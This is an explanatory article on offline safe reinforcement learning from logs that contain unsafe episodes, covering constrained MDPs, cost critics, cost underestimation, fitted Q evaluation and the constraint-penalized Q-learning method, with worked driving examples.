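# Offline safe reinforcement learning from datasets containing constraint violations

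## What does it mean to learn a safe policy from logs that contain unsafe episodes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical feedback, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed log of what other controllers or people did. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second kind of feedback, a cost, which measures unsafe behaviour separately from success at the task and must stay within a budget. Offline safe reinforcement learning combines the two, and the log normally includes unsafe episodes. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the problem with self-driving cars and industrial control, where the existing records may include high-speed collisions and nobody can collect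 more data.

### A driving log

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) released DSRL, a public collection of such logs for 38 simulated tasks. Nine of the tasks use MetaDrive, a self-driving simulator. Each driving log holds 1,000 episodes (single drives) of at most 1,000 time steps. At every step, the log records the state as 261 numbers and the action as two numbers. The car incurs a cost when it collides, leaves the road or speeds. The researchers varied how aggressively the recorded car drove, and the highest total cost of an episode is 50 in some logs and 85 in others.

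A much smaller log is enough to explain the ideas. Suppose that two drivers each make the same short trip many times, in equal numbers. The cautious driver approaches a junction slowly and waits for a gap. The hasty driver approaches briskly, pulls out without a gap and collides. Four kinds of record result:

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approach | slow | 2 | 0 | junction |
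| junction | wait | 3 | 0 | end |
| approach | brisk | 6 | 0 | junction |
| junction | pull out | 5 | 50 | end |

The reward measures progress, so the cautious driver earns a reward of 5 per trip with a cost of 0, and the hasty driver earns 11 with a cost of 50. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent has to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

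Many methods discount this sum by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with a corridor of three cells and a reward of 1 for leaving at the lower end. With γ = 0, only the last move before the exit has any value. With γ = 1, every move is worth 1 because the agent can always get out eventually, so the values don't help it choose a move. With γ = 0.9, the downward moves are worth 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the agent has a reason to take the shortest path.

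These values belong to the Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s, if the agent follows a given policy from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and E denotes an average over the possibilities. The equation matters in practice because it reduces a long future to a single step. A learner can take one record from the log, compute the right-hand side with its current estimates, and move the left-hand side towards the result. This operation is a Bellman backup. As *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, explains, backups carry information about value from a state back to the states before it. (Q-learning, a widely used family of methods, replaces the average over the policy's next actions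 with the best next action.)

The same operation works for cost. A cost critic is a learned function Qc(s, a) that estimates the total future cost after an action. If a policy pulls out at the junction half the time and γ = 0.9, the backup gives the brisk approach a Qc of 0 + 0.9 × (½ × 50 + ½ × 0) = 22.5, even though the cost in its own record is 0. For a policy that always waits, the brisk approach has a Qc of 0. A correct cost critic therefore attributes the collision to pulling out.

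### The constrained problem

The standard model for decisions of this kind is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward function, a cost function and a distribution of starting states. Xu and colleagues state the learning problem as follows, where R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected total cost, and l the budget:

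maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ l

The learner has no access to the transition probabilities, only a fixed set of records of the form (state, action, reward, cost, next state).

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the records. It is usually unknown, and often it is a mixture of several policies. Xu and colleagues define an empirical version as the fraction of a state's occurrences in the log that were followed by a given action. For a mixed log, this can be an average that matches none of the policies that produced it. At the junction, for example, it assigns a probability of one half to waiting and one half to pulling out, although neither driver behaved that way.

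Discounting future cost can change whether a policy meets its safety budget. Xu and colleagues discount future cost, while Liu and colleagues add up the undiscounted cost of a finite episode. A car that incurs one unit of cost on every tenth step of a 1,000-step drive has an undiscounted total of 100, but a discounted total of only about 10 with γ = 0.99. If the budget is 20, the undiscounted total is five times the budget, while the discounted total is well within it.

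### What a budget of 20 allows

Safety constraints in this literature differ in what they forbid. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, of which three kinds matter most here.

The constraint above, C(π) ≤ l, limits expected total cost, which is the average over many episodes. Wachi and colleagues describe it as concerned with "averaged" safety.

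A constraint on the probability of violation limits how often any violation occurs, whether that is a visit to a forbidden state or a total cost over the budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) apply the forbidden-state version to robots, requiring the robot to stay in a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. They point out that this requirement is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost, although such a limit can imply it if the cost function is suitably chosen.

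The strictest kind of constraint allows no violation in any state. Xu and colleagues call this a hard constraint, and call their own limit on average cost a soft one. A soft constraint with a limit of zero is effectively a hard one. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets this limit by requiring C(π) = 0. Cost is never negative, so its average can be zero only if the cost is zero at every step, apart from events of probability zero.

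In the junction example the three kinds lead to different policies, even though each of them takes the brisk approach:

| Constraint | Requirement | Largest share of trips that pull out | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | average cost at most 20 | 40% | 9.8 |
| Probability of violation | collision on at most 5% of trips | 5% | 9.1 |
| No violation in any state | no collision at all | 0% | 9.0 |

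In the top row, the best policy under an average budget of 20 collides on two trips in five, and each of those trips has a cost of 50. The policy uses the whole budget because doing so increases its reward. Randomising in this way can be optimal in other problems too. Feinberg and Shwartz prove in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* that a problem with M such constraints, if any policy can meet them, has an optimal randomised policy that needs at most M more actions than a non-randomised one. The example has one budget, and the extra action is pulling out.

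Liu and colleagues use a budget of 20 cost units per episode in all three of their task suites. This budget constrains the expected total cost, which is an average over episodes, so individual episodes can exceed it. A policy that incurs 21 units in 95 out of 100 episodes and none in the other five satisfies the constraint, with an average of 19.95. So does a policy that incurs 1,000 units in one episode out of 50 and none in the rest. The budget also does not usefully limit the chance of entering a forbidden state. Wachi and colleagues show that this chance is at most the expected number of steps spent in such states. That bound is informative when the expected number is 0.05, but not when it is 20, because a probability can never exceed 1.

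Whether a limit on the average is good enough depends on the harm. It probably is for wear on a motor. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates cumulative constraints with an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charger. A limit on the average would be the wrong requirement for this car, since a car that uses less than a full battery on average can still strand its passengers on many trips. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter constraints usually lower the reward.

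### Why keep the unsafe episodes?

Learning only from the episodes that stayed within the budget discards the records that show which situations are dangerous. If every cost in the log is zero, then Qc = 0 everywhere satisfies the Bellman equation, and the cost critic has no basis for distinguishing a gap in the traffic from an oncoming lorry. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) addresses this case, where the main log has no unsafe samples and at most 100 unsafe transitions are available separately. To make up for the missing examples, its method also requires a description of the constraint.

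In many logs, though not all, unsafe episodes also tend to have higher rewards. Liu and colleagues plotted the total reward of each logged episode against its total cost, and in most of the driving logs the highest reward rises with cost. The pattern is also pronounced in tasks with little randomness. It is much weaker in tasks where the starting position is random, because some episodes begin with a clear path to the goal and get a high reward with zero cost.

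The third reason is that an unsafe episode is rarely unsafe throughout. The hasty driver's approach was fast and harmless. Joining it to the cautious driver's wait gives a trip that no one drove, with a reward of 9 and no cost, compared with a reward of 5 for the best safe trip in the log. Researchers call this stitching. Bellman backups do it automatically because they work on single records, regardless of which episode each came from. Xu and colleagues' main argument against filtering is that a learner trained only on the safe policy's records loses the high-reward transitions it could have stitched. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for reusing the safe segments of unsafe episodes.

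Stitching assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, which Sutton and Barto call the Markov property. Suppose the log records the car's position at the junction but not its speed. The slow and brisk arrivals then look identical, and the stitched trip may be physically impossible, because a car that arrives briskly may be unable to stop. In a log with 261 numbers per state, two episodes will hardly ever pass through exactly the same state, so the learner also has to determine which states are similar enough to join.

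### The danger of copying the log

If unsafe episodes stay in the log, a learner may imitate them. The simplest example is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to reproduce the logged actions. A policy cloned from the full junction log pulls out half the time, at an expected cost of 25, which exceeds the budget of 20. A policy cloned from the safe trips alone incurs zero cost and earns a reward of 5.

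Liu and colleagues compared cloning all episodes with cloning only those within the cost budget, using nine driving logs and budgets of 10, 20 and 40. Averaged over the logs and budgets, cloning all episodes gave a cost of 2.06 times the budget and a reward of 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the lowest total reward recorded and 1 is the highest. Cloning only the episodes within the budget reduced the cost to 0.58 times the budget, but the reward fell to 0.18. On one log, with difficult roads and sparse traffic, cloning only these episodes still gave a cost of 3.25 times the budget. Imitating safe driving therefore doesn't always produce a safe policy, perhaps because the policy's small mistakes lead it into situations that the safe episodes don't contain.

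Most methods that do more than imitate the log still keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy, because value estimates become unreliable for actions that the log does not cover (extrapolation error). *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the two usual conditions, which are that expected cost stays within one limit and that the divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy stays within another. Xu and colleagues object that there may be no policy that satisfies both if the log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour.

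The objection is strongest for logs in which unsafe behaviour dominates, as the junction example shows. If half the logged trips pulled out, a policy that pulls out the permitted 40% of the time has a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, of only 0.02 from the logged behaviour. If nine in ten had pulled out, the divergence would be 0.75. A limit of 0.1 would be harmless for the first log but would rule out every policy within the budget for the second.

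The composition of the log also matters in experiments. Liu and colleagues built what they call tempting datasets by removing the highest-reward episodes from the low-cost half of the cost range, so the remaining high-reward episodes mostly had high costs. This usually raised the costs of the policies learned on their simulated-robot tasks from BulletSafetyGym.

### Safety in training and safety on the road

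An agent that learns from a log takes no actions in the world while it learns, so it cannot crash during training as an agent that learns by trial and error can. Wachi and colleagues therefore class all offline methods as safe during training. In their table of algorithms, they also mark which methods guarantee safety after learning has converged. Only two of the five offline methods they list for expected-cost constraints get that mark, and the method of Xu and colleagues is not one of them.

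Learning from a log is safe only in a limited sense. The recorded collisions still happened, and researchers normally judge progress by running the policy. Xu and colleagues evaluated theirs on ten episodes after every 5,000 of half a million training steps, or about 1,000 episodes per run. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a public road it would bring back the risk that learning from a log was supposed to avoid.

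C(π) is the expected cost of the episodes that the new policy will produce when deployed, whereas the log contains episodes that the behaviour policy produced. The log records no total cost for the stitched trip through the junction, so the learner must estimate it. The budget protects people on the road only to the extent that this estimate is accurate.

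## Why do cost estimates fail on actions the log does not contain?

The cost of the stitched trip through the junction is easy to estimate because the log contains both of its actions. Estimation is harder when the new policy picks an out-of-distribution action, one that the log rarely or never contains in similar states. When actions are continuous, as in the driving logs, a new policy will hardly ever repeat a logged action exactly, so the difficulty depends on how far its actions are from the logged ones.

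### How one missing action distorts the total

Suppose that a new policy approaches the junction briskly and then edges out, an action halfway between waiting and pulling out. Suppose also that edging out causes a collision on 60% of trips, so its true expected cost is 0.6 × 50 = 30. To update the brisk approach, the backup needs the value of whatever the new policy does next:

Qc(approach, brisk) = 0 + 0.9 × Qc(junction, edge out)

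No record in the log starts with edging out, so no backup ever sets the value on the right. A neural network still returns a number for it, but that number is a by-product of fitting the other records. It might lie near the 0 of waiting or near the 50 of pulling out. If it is 6, the brisk approach gets a cost of 5.4 instead of 27. Every entry in the record is correct, and the error comes only from the action that the policy supplied. Further backups then carry the error to the states before the approach, and eventually to the start of the trip.

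More training on the same log does not fix errors in the cost estimates for actions the log does not contain. Xu and colleagues point out that an online agent can correct such errors by trying the action and observing the result, but an offline agent cannot.

Small errors also add up. If the critic underestimates the cost of each step by 0.05 and γ = 0.99, it underestimates the total discounted cost by 0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, which is half of a budget of 10. An error of 0.05 would be hard to notice on a single step, particularly where the cost of a step is either 0 or 1.

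### The optimiser picks out the mistake

The next example has a budget of 10 and three possible actions. The figures are long-run totals.

| Action | In the log? | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | yes | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| C | no | 11 | 6 | 30 |

A constrained optimiser picks C every time, because C has the highest estimated reward and an estimated cost well within the budget. When the policy runs, it incurs a cost of 30, three times the budget. With the logged actions alone, the best policy would choose B two-thirds of the time and A otherwise, for a reward of about 7.7 and a cost of exactly 10. That mixture would still be best if the critic estimated C's cost correctly, even if C's true reward were 11, because mixing C with A until the cost reaches the budget gives a reward of only about 6.7.

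Many methods enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable weight that turns cost into a penalty on reward. The policy maximises Qr − λ(Qc − budget), where Qr is the reward critic, and λ rises while the estimated cost exceeds the budget. For action C, the estimated cost is 4 below the budget, so λ falls, but the true cost is 20 above it, so λ should rise. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the multiplier moves in the wrong direction and misleads the next policy update when the estimate and the true cost lie on opposite sides of the budget.

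Overestimating C's cost would have done much less damage. If the critic had put it at 60, the policy would have avoided C, at worst losing some reward if C was in fact safe. Errors on unseen actions don't cancel out, because the optimiser acts only on the ones that make an action look good. This is why Xu and colleagues deliberately raise the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions, and why *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) does so for unsafe logged actions as well.

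### Rewards need an order, costs need a level

A reward critic can be badly wrong and still be useful. If it overstates the reward of every action by 100, the best action is still the best. Wu and colleagues observe that inaccurate reward estimates can still improve a policy as long as they keep the actions in the right order. (Order is not quite enough when the best policy randomises, as the mixture of A and B does, because the sizes of the differences then matter too. Adding a constant to every reward still changes nothing.)

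A cost critic can rank every action correctly and still produce a policy that exceeds its budget, because the learner compares the cost estimate with a fixed number. Suppose the logged actions A and B have true costs of 2 and 14, and a critic halves both, to 1 and 7. The ranking is still correct, but a learner choosing between A and B under a budget of 10 will take B every time, and B's true cost exceeds the budget.

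### Why noisy estimates come out too low

When a policy picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, that estimate tends to be too low, even if the log covers every action. Suppose that two actions both have a true cost of 10, and that the critic's estimate for each is either 7 or 13, independently and with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the lower of the two is 13 only when both are 13, which happens a quarter of the time, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 8.5. With five such actions, the average falls to about 7.2.

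Wu and colleagues state the general result for noise with an average of zero:

E[min over a of (Qc(s, a) + noise)] ≤ min over a of Qc(s, a)

The lowest cost estimate can never be higher than the estimate for the action with the lowest true cost. That estimate equals the true minimum on average, so the lowest estimate is on average no higher than the true minimum.

A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier weighs cost against reward instead of minimising cost alone, so the inequality does not directly apply to it, but a similar argument does. Let f(a) = Qr(a) − λQc(a) be the true objective, and suppose that only the cost estimates are noisy. The policy picks the action a* that maximises f(a) − λ × noise(a). On average, this maximum is at least as large as the maximum of f, which f(a*) cannot exceed. The average of −λ × noise(a*) therefore cannot be negative, so when λ is above zero, the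 noise on the chosen action's cost averages zero or less.

The backup then uses the low estimate as a training target for earlier states, so the bias accumulates. Wu and colleagues expect this bias to be worse for methods that learn from data collected by other policies, because those methods' estimates already have larger errors.

Reward learning has the opposite problem, overestimation, and a common remedy is to train two critics and use the lower value. Doing this for costs would worsen the underestimation, and Xu and colleagues use it only for their reward critics. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, instead used the higher value from two cost critics. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to correlation between the two networks.

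Sparse costs make the problem worse. If an action causes a collision with a cost of 50 on 2% of occasions, its expected cost is 1. In a log with 20 records of the action, the chance of seeing no collisions is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The average estimate over many such logs would be correct, but in most of them the estimated cost would be zero. Among 20 actions of this kind, about 13 would have an estimated cost of zero, and a policy that minimises estimated cost would almost always choose one of those.

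### Underestimation measured in online learning

The direct measurements of error in cost estimates come from online learning, where researchers can run the current policy and compare its actual cost with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to a standard algorithm, and measured the actual cost as the average discounted cost over 100 test episodes. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy often exceeded the budget.

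Gao and colleagues averaged over 1,000 episodes and found that two other methods, constrained policy optimisation and PID Lagrangian, consistently underestimated cost. Both methods learn from data that the current policy has just collected, so a mismatch between the policy and its data cannot be the only cause.

In 2026, Li, Kooij and Spaan reported similar online evidence for sparse costs in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*. They trained simulated robots on five navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode, using ten random seeds for each method. Early in training, the cost critics underestimated costs, and the policies exceeded the limit both while collecting data and in tests. The bias in the cost estimates of their own method, COX-Q, shrank towards zero as training continued.

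Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, underestimating them is the major bottleneck, more so than how the agent explores. Their main evidence is that replacing the exploration strategy made little difference on the navigation tasks. The strategy intervenes when reward and cost pull the action in opposite directions, which happened in fewer than 10% of cases over the first 200,000 steps. On robots with a speed limit, where the cost signal is immediate, the exploration strategy did affect the cost incurred while collecting data. These results are reasonable evidence against exploration as the cause, but Li and colleagues did not test whether correcting the underestimation alone would eliminate the violations.

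Gao and colleagues came closer to such a test by adding a cost to states that resembled stored unsafe ones. The bias then moved towards zero, and the policies exceeded the budget less often. Adding a fixed constant to every estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more budget violations than one of 3.

None of these measurements used a fixed log. An offline learner faces the same bias from noise, as well as error from actions missing from the log, and cannot collect new data to reduce either. It may still do better than an unrestrained online learner if it keeps its policy close to the logged actions.

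### Fitted Q evaluation

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a policy would perform from data that another policy collected. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed a simple method for this, fitted Q evaluation (FQE). It turns the Bellman equation into a series of ordinary regression problems. To estimate the cost of a policy π:

1. Start with an arbitrary function Q₀.
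2. For every record, compute a target y = c + γ × Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)), where c is the logged cost, s′ the logged next state and π(s′) the action that π would take there.
3. Fit a new function Qₖ that predicts y from the logged state and action.
4. Repeat K times, then average the final function over the starting states, using the action that π takes in each.

If Q₀ is zero everywhere, the first round on the junction log gives pulling out a cost of 50 and the other logged actions a cost of 0. The second round correctly gives the brisk approach a cost of 0.9 × 50 = 45 if π pulls out, and 0 if π waits. But if π edges out, the second round uses Q₁(junction, edge out), which the regression had no data to fit. When FQE evaluates a fixed policy, it does not minimise over actions, so it avoids the bias that minimising introduces, but it has no protection against extrapolation error.

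Le and colleagues prove a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true cost C(π) and the estimate Ĉ(π) satisfy

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ √γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2) × [√β × (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) × C̄ / √(1 − γ)]

Here C̄ is the largest possible total cost, and ε is the regression error due to limited data. The number of records needed grows as C̄⁴/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The term d measures how badly the chosen family of functions can fail to represent the result of a backup. The last term shrinks as the number of rounds K increases.

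In the error bound, the concentration coefficient β measures the mismatch between the policy and the log. The regression controls the average error over the log, but the error must be small on average over the states and actions that π reaches. The proof converts one average to the other by multiplying by the largest ratio of π's distribution to the log's, and β combines these ratios over all future steps, with discounting. If an action makes up 1% of the log's choices in some state and π always takes it, the ratio for that choice is 100. Because the bound contains a square root, a β of 100 multiplies the regression error by 10. If the log lacks the action, the ratio is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

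The printed inequality fails for small discount factors. When γ = 0, its right-hand side is zero, but FQE is then a regression on immediate costs and can still be inaccurate. The inequality fails because a step in the proof drops the ratio for the policy's first action. At γ = 0.99, that step is valid as long as the ratio is below about 9,800, so the mistake matters mainly when the log does not contain the first action.

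### Learning a constrained policy with FQE

Le and colleagues built FQE into a complete learning method, constrained batch policy learning (CBPL). CBPL minimises a main cost, which is equivalent to maximising a reward, while keeping other costs within limits. The method resembles a repeated game between a policy and a set of Lagrange multipliers.

In each round, the learner adds the constraint costs, weighted by the current multipliers, to the main cost and uses fitted Q iteration to find a policy for the combined cost. Fitted Q iteration works like FQE, except that its target uses the action with the lowest estimated cost in the next state instead of a given policy's action. Choosing the lowest estimate introduces the bias from minimising. FQE then estimates the new policy's costs separately, and the learner adjusts the multipliers by comparing those estimates with the limits. The rounds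 stop when neither side of the game can improve its estimated position by more than a chosen amount. The result is a mixture of the policies from all rounds, with one drawn at random for each run. The limits therefore apply to the mixture's average costs, and some of the policies may exceed them.

The guarantee requires β to be finite for every sequence of policies, including sequences the learner would never use. Le and colleagues show that β is at most L × M if the log's behaviour policy chooses every action in every state with a probability above 1/M, and no policy reaches any state more than L times as often as the log does. Their remark that β is finite in any problem with finitely many states and actions needs a condition on the log to be true, because by their own definition β is infinite when the log lacks a reachable action, such as edging out at the junction.

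A "combination lock" illustrates the danger. It is a chain of states in which one action moves the agent a step forward and the other sends it back to the start, and only the last state carries a reward. If the behaviour policy chooses between the two actions with equal probability, and the chain takes 20 forward moves, each attempt from the start has about a one-in-a-million chance (2⁻²⁰) of success. If the last state carried a large cost instead of a reward, the chain would look harmless in almost every log of ordinary size.

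Le and colleagues tested CBPL on two simulated tasks. In one, FrozenLake, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with holes. The log held 5,000 episodes from a shortest-path policy with random mistakes added. The limit on the rate of falling into a hole was 0.1, about three-quarters of the rate in the log. CBPL stayed within the limit throughout and matched the main cost of an online learner that ignored the constraint.

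The other task was a car-racing game played from raw images, with 12 possible actions and about 94,000 records from a randomised driver. The two constraints limited braking and distance from the centre of the lane. CBPL broke the braking limit in several early rounds but then met both limits, with a main cost comparable to that of the unconstrained online driver. FQE was also clearly more accurate here than three methods that reweight logged outcomes by how likely the new policy is to produce them.

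These are good results, but the logs suited the method. Both logs came from behaviour with deliberate randomness and a small set of actions, which is close to the theory's assumptions. Xu and colleagues object that real logs usually lack such exploration, especially when actions are continuous and the state has many dimensions. The racing constraints also produced frequent signals, unlike collisions.

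The published guarantee for the whole method also needs a correction. As printed, it allows each constraint to exceed its limit by 2(V̄ + ω)/B plus the FQE error, where B is the largest total weight of the multipliers, ω is the stopping threshold, and V̄ = C̄ + BḠ, with Ḡ the largest possible constraint cost. This allowance is more than 2Ḡ however large B is, so the guarantee holds for any policy. A lemma in the same proof gives 2(C̄ + ω)/B instead, which does shrink as B grows, and substituting it makes the guarantee meaningful. Increasing B requires more data, however, because the required number of records grows with V̄⁴. The printed update for the multipliers also has the wrong sign, as it lowers the weight on a constraint when the policy exceeds the limit, while the convergence proof requires the weight to rise.

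### Covering only the policy in question

Evaluating one policy does not require a log that covers every possible policy. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, assume only that the evaluated policy visits no state-action pair more than C times as often as the log does. After many rounds of FQE, their bound on its error is approximately √(C × e) / (1 − γ), where e combines the effects of limited data and a limited function family. They warn that evaluation on offline data often produces large extrapolation errors. Their assumption depends on the training method having already kept the policy near the log, so it restricts the policy as well as the data.

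Even this bound is far too loose to certify a budget. Suppose γ = 0.99, the cost is at most 1 per step, the policy matches the log perfectly (C = 1) and the function family adds no error of its own. With the constants that Luo and colleagues give, guaranteeing an estimate within one cost unit with 95% probability would take more than six billion records. A DSRL driving log has at most one million. Actual errors may be much smaller than the worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

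Another approach bounds the new policy's true cost using its distance from the behaviour policy, without estimating that cost. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove that the new policy's expected cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most a term proportional to √(2D) / (1 − γ)², where D limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in both directions. They interpret this as a guarantee that the new policy is at least as safe as the old one, but the inequality permits an increase in cost. With D = 0.02, the divergence between pulling out on 40% of trips and on half of them, and a cost of at most 1 per step, the permitted increase is about 2,000 units at γ = 0.99, although the discounted cost of any policy under those conditions is at most 100.

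## How does constraint-penalized Q-learning work, and what does its proof establish?

Constraint-penalized Q-learning (CPQ) treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Xu and colleagues designed it to replace the most obvious approach to learning safely from logged data, which limits the expected cost and keeps the new policy close to the behaviour policy.

### The case against staying close

The obvious method trains a reward critic Qr and a cost critic Qc, and then solves

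maximise E[Qr(s, a)] subject to E[Qc(s, a)] ≤ l and D(π, πβ) ≤ ξ

Here l is the budget, πβ is the behaviour policy, D is a divergence, and ξ is a small tolerance. On a mixed log the two conditions can contradict each other, as in the junction log, where the behaviour policy pulled out on nine trips in ten. The safest policy within a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.1 from that log still pulls out on about 74% of trips, at an expected cost of 37 against a budget of 20. Better critics or longer training cannot resolve this conflict. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* still lists it among the field's basic difficulties in 2026.

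However, a divergence depends on how often an action appears in the log. Suppose a cautious action makes up 1% of a log of a million records. A policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the logged behaviour, which would exceed any reasonable tolerance. Yet the log holds 10,000 examples of the action, which should be enough to estimate its cost. CPQ is therefore designed to test whether the log contains an action at all, regardless of how common it is.

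Staying close to the log doesn't guarantee accurate estimates either. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared predicted with actual reward on three logs from a simulated hopping robot. BEAR, a method that keeps its policy near the log, overestimated its policy's value on all three, by 4, 66 and 1,399 points. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the reward estimates of actions that the policy favours and raises those of logged actions, underestimated the value by 7 to 43 points. These are errors in reward, but they show that penalising unfamiliar actions can produce cautious underestimates instead of dangerous overestimates.

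Another way to resolve the conflict is to change the log. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) also observes that closeness to a log does not imply safety when the log contains unsafe states. It therefore requires a behaviour policy that never leaves the safe set, so that staying within that policy's range is itself the safety constraint. This requirement excludes the unsafe episodes, which CPQ is meant to use.

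### Step 1: raise the cost of unfamiliar actions

A cost critic normally minimises the squared gap between its estimate and the result of a Bellman backup, written TQc(s, a) = c + γE[Qc(s′, a′)]. CPQ adds a second term:

minimise E[(Qc(s, a) − TQc(s, a))²] − α × E[Qc(s, ã)]

The first average runs over the logged records. In the second, ã is an unfamiliar action drawn from a distribution ν, and α is a positive weight. Because of the minus sign, raising the critic's estimates for actions drawn from ν lowers the loss. The first term keeps the estimates for logged actions close to their backups.

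To find the unfamiliar actions, CPQ uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained on the log beforehand. The encoder turns a state and an action into a normal distribution over a short code, and the decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and also pulls the codes towards a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Actions that fit the usual behaviour should therefore get codes near that standard. For a code of one number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL divergence from the standard is

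½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A code with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 has a divergence of 0.17, while one with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of 4.8. CPQ counts an action as unfamiliar if its divergence is at least a threshold d. At each training step, it samples ten actions from the current policy in each logged state and raises the average cost estimate of the unfamiliar ones. If none are unfamiliar, the extra term is zero.

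The encoder was trained only on logged actions, so its output for a very different action is itself an extrapolation. It could give such an action an ordinary code, and the action would then go unpenalized. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* instead generates candidate state-action pairs, passes them through its autoencoder again, and treats a pair as out-of-distribution if its reconstruction error is too large, for instance larger than for 95% of the training pairs.

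Xu and colleagues tune α automatically. It rises while the average estimated cost of unfamiliar actions is below 1.5 × l. This target is higher than the budget, l, because the next step rejects only actions whose estimated cost exceeds l. But the target applies to the average, so individual unfamiliar actions can still have estimates below the budget. With a budget of 10, for example, estimates of 6 and 24 average 15, so α stops rising and the next step doesn't reject the first action.

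### Steps 2 and 3: count only the rewards of affordable actions

The raised cost estimates are wrong on purpose, and the distortion can extend to logged actions that resemble unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a policy trained on Qr − λQc with this critic did not work well. CPQ therefore uses the cost critic only for a yes-or-no check. Its reward backup is

Qr(s, a) = r + γ × E[1(Qc(s′, a′) ≤ l) × Qr(s′, a′)]

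The indicator 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so future reward counts only if the next action's estimated cost is within the budget.

The third step applies the same check when it improves the policy:

maximise over π: E[1(Qc(s, a) ≤ l) × Qr(s, a)], with a drawn from π

The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) describes CPQ as an extension of CQL to safe learning. Xu and colleagues explain that they did not simply mirror CQL by raising the cost of every action the policy picks, because many of those actions are in the log and penalising them would make the policy worse.

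For the three-action example of the previous section, with its budget of 10, the steps give:

| Action | Cost estimate before step 1 | Cost estimate after step 1 | Reward estimate | Reward after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| C (not in the log) | 6 | 15 | 11 | 0 |

CPQ picks A and avoids C, whose true cost was 30. But it earns less than the best policy, which mixed A and B for a reward of about 7.7 at a cost of exactly 10. CPQ applies the cost limit to each action separately, which rules out B. As the budget grows from 2 to 14, the reward of the best mixture rises steadily from 5 to 9, while CPQ's reward stays at 5 until the budget reaches 14 and then jumps to 9. CPQ therefore solves a stricter problem than the original, because it limits the estimated future cost of every action instead of the average cost.

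To see how the steps work over time, take the junction log with a budget of 20 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the policy starts by choosing each logged action half the time. Both approaches then have an estimated cost of 22.5, which is over the budget, so CPQ counts neither one's value. At the junction, however, waiting scores 3 and pulling out scores 0, so the policy learns to wait. The estimated cost of both approaches then falls to 0, and the brisk one scores 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.7, against 4.7 for the slow one. CPQ therefore learns the stitched trip, a brisk approach followed by waiting, which neither driver made.

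### What the penalty amounts to

Xu and colleagues' first theorem gives the value at which the cost estimates settle. It assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and exact backups. Setting the derivative of the step 1 loss to zero gives the update

Q̂c(s, a) = TQ̂c(s, a) + b(s, a), where b(s, a) = (α/2) × ν(a|s) / πβ(a|s)

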